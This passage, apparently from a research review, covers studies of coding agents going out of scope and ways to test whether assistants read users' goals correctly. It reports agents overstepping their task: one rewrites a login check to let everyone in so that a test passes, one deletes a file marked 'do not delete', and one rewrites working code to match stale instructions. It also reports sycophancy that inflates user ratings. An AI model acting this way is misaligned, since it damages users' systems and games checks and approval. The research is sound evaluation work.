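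How often an agent went out of scope depended more on the surrounding software, which gives the model its tools and decides when it may use them, than on the model itself. OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues, went out of scope in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. With the same model, Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed 74.8% of its tasks, slightly more than the others, so its lower rate did not come from doing less work.

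Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents handle permission. But they had switched off confirmation prompts, including those in OpenHands, so OpenHands' lower rate cannot come from users refusing permission. The experiment does not show which part of OpenHands' design made it more restrained.

### Weak inference or a reasonable reading

According to Qu and colleagues, an agent that sees a statement of scope stops inferring the boundaries and just matches the text. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of security research, interprets the result in the same way. But an agent that was excellent at inferring scope would also behave differently when told more. A person asked to "clean up this folder" might well delete more than if asked to "delete only temporary files", because the first instruction leaves open whether an old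 backup is clutter. This difference would not show that the person was only matching words.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar effect in projects where a file of instructions for agents contradicted the working code. Codex CLI rewrote the code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. It never rewrote the code this way when one clarifying sentence was added. Claude Code left the existing code alone with or without the sentence. Because the file did contradict the code, rewriting the code was a possible, though drastic, interpretation of the instructions.

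Individual runs from the benchmark of Qu and colleagues are better evidence of weak inference than the overall rates. In one, the user asked Claude Code to make a failing test pass, and it rewrote the program's login check to let everyone in. In another, OpenHands deleted a file marked "do not delete", even though this version of the prompt stated what was out of scope. Neither request seems to have a reasonable reading that permits this. Deleting an unlabelled old script during a clean-up is much easier to defend. Human raters reviewed 50 runs, including 25 that the benchmark's rules had flagged as out of scope. They agreed with 19 of those flags and found the other six runs defensible. All six came from one type of scenario, in which an empty folder could trigger the rule.

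To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could compare how an agent handles requests whose context makes the scope clear and requests whose context leaves it open. An agent that infers scope poorly would go too far with both kinds, while one that interprets requests reasonably would go too far mainly when the scope is unclear. Even a reasonable guess would not justify deleting the only copy of a password, because the user could not undo the mistake.

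Sometimes an agent discovers that it needs to change a file outside the permitted scope. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes three options: forbid the change, have the agent request permission, or let it extend the scope and record why. Forbidding the change may make a correct solution impossible. If the agent extends its own scope, the user may learn of the change only afterwards, which is more acceptable when the file is easy to restore.

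### Written rules and narrower tools

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on about 7,400 narrow tasks, such as completing one function, deleting a named file or running a function. Several of its 11 measures, such as whether the code has valid syntax, concern the quality of the work rather than its scope. The models date from 2025, so the exact rates it reports are probably out of date.

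When asked to complete a function, OpenHands with GPT-5 also changed the description supplied with it in 59% of cases, compared with 2% for Claude Code. But when asked to run or test a function, Claude Code left unrequested files behind in 79% of cases. The benchmark allowed agents to write a separate test if they needed one, so its mistake may often have been failing to delete the test afterwards.

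The surrounding software again made a large difference. When running or testing functions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenHands made unnecessary changes to the computer's set-up in 53% of cases, compared with 11% for smolagents and 5% for Agno. OpenHands was the most restrained agent in Qu and colleagues' benchmark, so restraint in one kind of task may not carry over to another.

The researchers then compared written rules about staying within the task with specialised tools, including one that edits only a single function. Their full method, CODE-KIT, has another model choose the rules and tools that suit each task. These are the results for OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

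| Share of tasks with the problem | Unchanged | Written rules | Specialised tools | CODE-KIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered supplied code or descriptions | 16.9% | 18.6% | 9.6% | 10.7% |
| Modified unrelated files | 15.2% | 10.7% | 11.8% | 10.1% |
| Changed the computer's set-up unnecessarily | 26.2% | 17.6% | 18.4% | 16.4% |
| Average of all 11 measures | 18.2% | 17.0% | 15.8% | 12.3% |

Do and colleagues conclude that instructions are not enough unless the tools also limit what the agent can do. The averages support this, but they include measures unrelated to scope. Written rules alone worked about as well as specialised tools at preventing changes to unrelated files and to the computer's set-up. The tools were clearly better only at protecting the supplied code and descriptions. The specialised tools might have helped more if OpenHands had not kept its general file editor and command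 line, which let it bypass them.

### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

An agent can also avoid overreach by asking first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, but their interruptions increased more slowly than Claude Code's questions and were less frequent overall.

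Interruptions depended on experience as well. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let Claude Code work without approving each action, and stepped in when something went wrong. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
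|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
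| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and counting its questions cannot rule out either problem. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks need a question. One agent asks in 12 tasks, including 8 of those 10, so it asks four unnecessary questions and misses two necessary ones. Another asks in 30 tasks, including only 5 of the 10, so it asks 25 unnecessary questions and still misses five necessary ones.

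Users often object only after the agent has finished, so comparing questions with interruptions does not solve the problem. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-chat in which users interrupted 5% of interactions but pushed back against the agent's output in 41% of turns. Frequent approval requests can also lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

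Questions are least likely to prevent overreach when the agent sees nothing to ask about. In the session about the slides, the agent assumed that the developer wanted a different format. The task was also simple, and Claude Code asks questions least often on simple tasks. Even the most common kind of question, which offers a choice between approaches, might not have helped, because a developer who wants to know why a slide is in landscape doesn't need two ways of changing it.

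## Testing whether an assistant reads the goal correctly

When a coding agent edits a file in response to a "why?" question, the user can see the mistake. Misjudging whether a goal is open-ended or bounded is harder to notice, because a polished draft looks like good work even if the user wasn't ready for one. To detect this error, a developer needs conversations that differ in little besides the kind of goal, which must be known for each one.

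### Pairs of conversations with the same opening

The developer could write the conversations in pairs. Both conversations in a pair open with the same request, but only one user has a completion condition, and later messages gradually reveal which one. In this invented pair, Dana and Luis each have to give a toast.

| Message | Dana (bounded) | Luis (open-ended) | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Can you help with a toast for my sister's wedding?" | The same | None |
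| 2 | "It's in June." | The same | None |
| 3 | "It should last two minutes." | "I keep starting it and deleting it." | Weak |
| 4 | "I know which story to tell. It just needs writing up." | "I don't know what I want to say about her." | Strong |

Since the topic and the opening are identical, an assistant can't do well just by assuming that people who mention toasts want a draft. Qu and colleagues similarly isolated the effect of scope by removing the statement of what the user had authorised.

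To test the estimate, the developer gives every assistant the same fixed transcript and asks after each message how likely the user's goal is to be open-ended. The developer should ask this in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question can't influence the assistant's replies. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) used this technique to have models rank 15 possible tasks after every turn.

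The estimates for Dana and Luis should be the same after the first two messages and then move apart. A suitable score is the squared error, (p − o)², where p is the estimated probability of an open-ended goal and o is 1 if the goal is open-ended and 0 if it is bounded. Lower scores are better. Dana's goal is bounded, so an estimate of 0.6 scores 0.36 and a more confident 0.9 scores 0.81. The pairs contain equal numbers of each kind of goal, so the developer should weight the scores to match real use. If 30% of real goals are open-ended, an assistant that always answers 0.3 has an average error of 0.21. An assistant has to average less than 0.21 to show that it learned anything from the conversation.

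Scoring confidence can reveal progress that mostly doesn't show up in accuracy. When Dai and colleagues trained a small model with reinforcement learning on a shopping task, it chose the right product only 8.4 percentage points more often. But the share of conversations in which it was confident and wrong fell from 53.0% to 18.8%.

The assistant's response needs a separate score, based on what the user has said so far. After the first message, asking whether the user already knows what they want to say is a good reply to both Dana and Luis. After the fourth message, the assistant should ask Dana for her story and write it up, but show Luis a few possible angles. As in the tests of clarification, questions the assistant should have asked but didn't need a separate count from questions it asked unnecessarily.

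The final result has to come from live conversations. The developer can check Dana's toast against a completion condition she wrote down beforehand. They could ask Luis whether he now knows what he wants to say, and ask him again the next day.

Dai and colleagues' results show why one overall score is not enough. Models typically identified the right product about 25% of the time from their own conversations, but 49.5% of the time from conversations in which a person had asked the questions. At least for the five products in that comparison, the models could interpret good evidence but were poor at obtaining it.

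An assistant can also reach a correct result by a lucky guess. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) tested two published clarification methods, which succeeded on 53% and 56% of shopping tasks. The share of tasks where a method succeeded after learning everything the user had left out was only 15% for the first and 27% for the second.

### Sessions in which the goal changes

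Some sessions should move between exploring and a definite task. Luis might choose a childhood story and ask for a 200-word version, which makes his goal bounded. Then he reads it aloud, decides that it is more about him than his sister, and goes back to exploring. The script marks both changes, and the developer counts how many messages pass before the assistant's estimate and replies reflect each change. Other sessions should have no change, to test whether the assistant detects changes that didn't happen.

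Existing tests cover part of this. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) has 315 customer-service tasks with explicit sequences of goals, and measures how quickly an assistant recovers after a change. In Drift-Bench++ (Zhang, Chao and colleagues), the user's goal changes without announcement, sometimes because of a question the assistant asked. Each session has a fixed number of opportunities for change, so assistants that ask more questions don't face more changes. However, these users move from one definite task to another, which doesn't test a return to exploring. The conversations that Tack and colleagues built don't test it either, because they end with a complete request.

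Speed alone is a poor measure of how well an assistant adapts. In shopping tests by Zhang, Chao and colleagues, an assistant that never asked questions had the fastest reaction time, 4.2 compared with 10.1 for the most successful assistant. But it succeeded in only 46% of the sessions in which the goal changed, compared with 53% for the most successful assistant. The reaction times also covered only successful sessions, so they left out cases where an assistant never adapted to the new goal.

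### Who supplies the true label

The writer of a scripted conversation chooses the user's goal, and so knows whether it is open-ended or bounded. But the cues in the script are only as realistic as the writer's idea of how people talk. With real users, the label has to come from the user, because outside readers see the same words as the assistant and would also be guessing.

Before the session, participants could privately write down a condition for calling the task done, or say they don't know. Afterwards, they would say whether they judged the result by that condition. Someone who wrote a condition and used it had a bounded goal, and someone who could not write one had an open-ended goal. If a participant wrote a condition but abandoned it, the goal may have changed or never have been firm. The developer should label these sessions "uncertain" and report them separately, since dropping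 them would leave only the easy cases.

Asking may also affect the answer, because Luis could invent a condition just to fill in the form. To check for this, the developer could wait until after the session to ask half the participants, and see whether the two groups behave differently.

Dai and colleagues concluded that they could not capture abstract intent in human participants. Their participants described tasks they had already completed, so they knew what they wanted. The test proposed here is less demanding, because Luis only has to know whether he has worked out what to say in his toast.

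### Why accuracy cannot rank two assistants

A test might have 100 sessions, 70 with bounded goals and 30 with open-ended ones. Assistant A treats every goal as bounded, while Assistant B tries to tell the two kinds apart.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded goals read correctly | 70 of 70 | 56 of 70 |
| Open-ended goals read correctly | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% |
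| Total cost if misreading an open-ended goal costs 5 and a bounded one 1 | 150 | 44 |
| Total cost with those costs reversed | 30 | 76 |

B makes 6 mistakes on open-ended goals and 14 on bounded ones. If the first kind has a weight of 5 and the second a weight of 1, B's total is 6 × 5 + 14 × 1 = 44. With the weights reversed, it is 6 × 1 + 14 × 5 = 76, and A is better despite its lower accuracy. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so it ranks the assistants correctly only if the two kinds of mistake are similarly harmful. In this example, B is better whenever misreading an open-ended goal is more than 0.58 times as harmful as misreading a bounded one.

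The loss from a mistake depends on what the assistant does afterward. In the earlier essay example, with a penalty of 1 for asking a question, treating Luis's goal as bounded lowered the value of the reply from 8 to 1, and treating Dana as if she were exploring lowered it from 9 to 6. Weighting the mistakes by these losses of 7 and 3 gives totals of 210 for A and 84 for B. A service whose users mostly have urgent deadlines might need the opposite weighting.

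The mix of users also affects the comparison. If only 5 of the 100 goals were open-ended and B still read 80% of each kind correctly, A would be right 95 times and B 80 times. With the original penalties of 5 and 1, their totals would be almost equal, at 25 and 24.

A real test would need more than 100 sessions, because with 24 correct out of 30, B's true success rate on open-ended goals could plausibly be from 63% to 90%.

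### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Testing with people is expensive, so developers often use simulated users. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) checked how well this works, using 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. About half were maths tutoring, and the rest were document writing. They then had GPT-4o play the user and, in a separate step, rate the assistants, and they compared its ratings with the human ones.

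With a basic simulator, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents, where 1 would mean the same ranking. Giving the simulator a profile of a real user's preferences or style raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. The profile also shortened its tutoring messages from about 90 words to 24, still longer than the real users' average of 16. The correlations compare averages for groups of conversations, so they don't show that a simulator can predict one person's rating.

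Studies from 2026 found larger problems in customer-service tests. One of them, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues), recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

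Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. On a realism scale from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The GPT-4o simulator was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which volunteered more information and complained less. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which drew on 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, similarly found that simulated users struggled to reproduce the friction that real users cause.

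Better instructions may not fix this. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated search users averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real ones. Changing the prompt altered the averages, but a classifier could still easily tell the two apart. *PersonaForge* (2026) is more encouraging, since people judged 72% of its simulated conversations to be human, compared with 75% of real ones. But it used only 16 conversations of each type, and a simulated user can sound human while pursuing the wrong goal.

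Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested for this problem. They replayed real sessions with the same opening request but introduced one of ten faults into the simulated user, such as a different hidden goal or a willingness to approve broken work. Three existing sets of realism measures each detected only five or six of the faults. The measures' combined scores even favoured the simulated users who approved broken work.

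The researchers' own measures detected all ten failures, but the researchers had designed those measures with these failures in mind. One group of measures also gave simulated users higher realism scores when their sessions were cut short, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real people do. When the researchers compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, none was best at all three of ranking agents, matching overall behaviour and staying faithful to individual users. Faithfulness matters most for the paired test, because Dana's label becomes wrong if the simulated Dana drifts into exploring.

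### Simulating someone who does not know what they want

A model playing Dana has to hold back what she knows, while one playing Luis has to act as if it doesn't know which toast he will eventually choose, which is harder if its instructions describe that toast.

Models are bad at simulating people who know less than they do. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real pupils answered 68.7% of questions correctly, while simulated pupils answered nearly all of them correctly, and more capable models were less realistic. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this "competence leakage" and examines it in 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated learners. The problem also affects opinions. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), models were told that the person they were playing knew nothing about certain items, but they still rated real items with favourable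 reputations 0.32 higher than invented equivalents.

Many simulated users also know what they want from the start. Dou and colleagues took their profiles from finished conversations, so a simulated writer may begin with preferences that the real writer formed only while reading drafts. Their human participants had also answered at least six questions about the document before they started. *π-Bench* (2026) fixes the user's hidden intents in advance and ends the session when all of them are resolved. This design suits users who haven't stated their intent, but not users who are still forming it.

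One remedy is to keep the answer away from the model. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) sorts what a user might say into three levels of depth and sets rules for when each becomes available. In Drift-Bench++, a separate program chooses what to reveal, and the language model only puts it into words. DiscoverLLM's simulator limits what the user can say about an undiscovered intent. Such rules may reduce leakage, but they still assume that Luis already has an answer to find.

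In *Flipping the Dialogue*, a model trained on real users' messages sometimes made demands that weren't in its instructions, while the prompted simulators did not. Luis might well do the same. But a developer couldn't tell whether a new demand was a discovery or a mistake, so they wouldn't know how to score the assistant's response.

Dai and colleagues found that assistants identified the right product about equally often with real users (40.9%) and simulated ones (42.0%). Those real users already knew what they wanted, so the result supports using simulators for people like Dana more than for people like Luis. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of tasks. For the paired test, that smaller set should include many open-ended sessions.

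### Satisfaction, completion time and later edits

Developers often judge an assistant by its ratings, its speed or how little users change its work. An assistant can sometimes score higher on each of these measures by misreading the goal.

| Measure | What it can reward with Dana | What it can reward with Luis |
|---|---|---|
| High satisfaction | Praising a toast that runs too long | Praising his first idea so that he stops looking |
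| Short completion time | Skipping a question she needed to answer | Getting him to settle for the first draft |
| Few later edits | Fluent text that hides a mistake | A polished toast that says nothing he cares about |

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. People rated their satisfaction with a version told to put accuracy before agreement at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. Yet in a separate test, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time after repeated challenges, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary one. People may have disliked its tone rather than its accuracy, since the instructions affected both. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) likewise found that people who chatted with a sycophantic model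 trusted its performance 8% more than people who used a less agreeable one.

Ratings also vary widely between people. When two of Dou and colleagues' participants used the same assistant to write on the same topic, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten in 41.9% of cases. An automatic check can't simply replace people's ratings. In the customer-service study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

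Completion time is a useful measure for Dana once the developer has checked that the toast meets her condition. For Luis, an hour may mean he explored productively or was stuck. A study also has to let people stop when they are finished, which the DiscoverLLM experiment did not do.

The number of edits depends heavily on the editor. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) found that teachers accepted 77.8% of 1,349 AI-written comments unchanged. Half the teachers edited fewer than 6% of the comments they reviewed, while the most active tenth edited about two-thirds. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors with doctorates made substantially more edits to AI-written abstracts than less experienced authors did. People may also make few edits because they are anchored on the draft. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) cites earlier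 evidence that editors sometimes keep flawed machine-written text.

More editing doesn't always improve the work either. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised emails using AI feedback. Those using an accuracy-focused AI added an average of 14.7 words, compared with 6.7 for those using a mildly sycophantic one, but there was no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails.

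Asking people why they made each edit would be more informative than counting the edits. If Dana cuts her toast from four minutes to two, the assistant missed her condition. If Luis deletes most of a draft and keeps one sentence about his sister, that draft may have been the most useful thing the assistant wrote.
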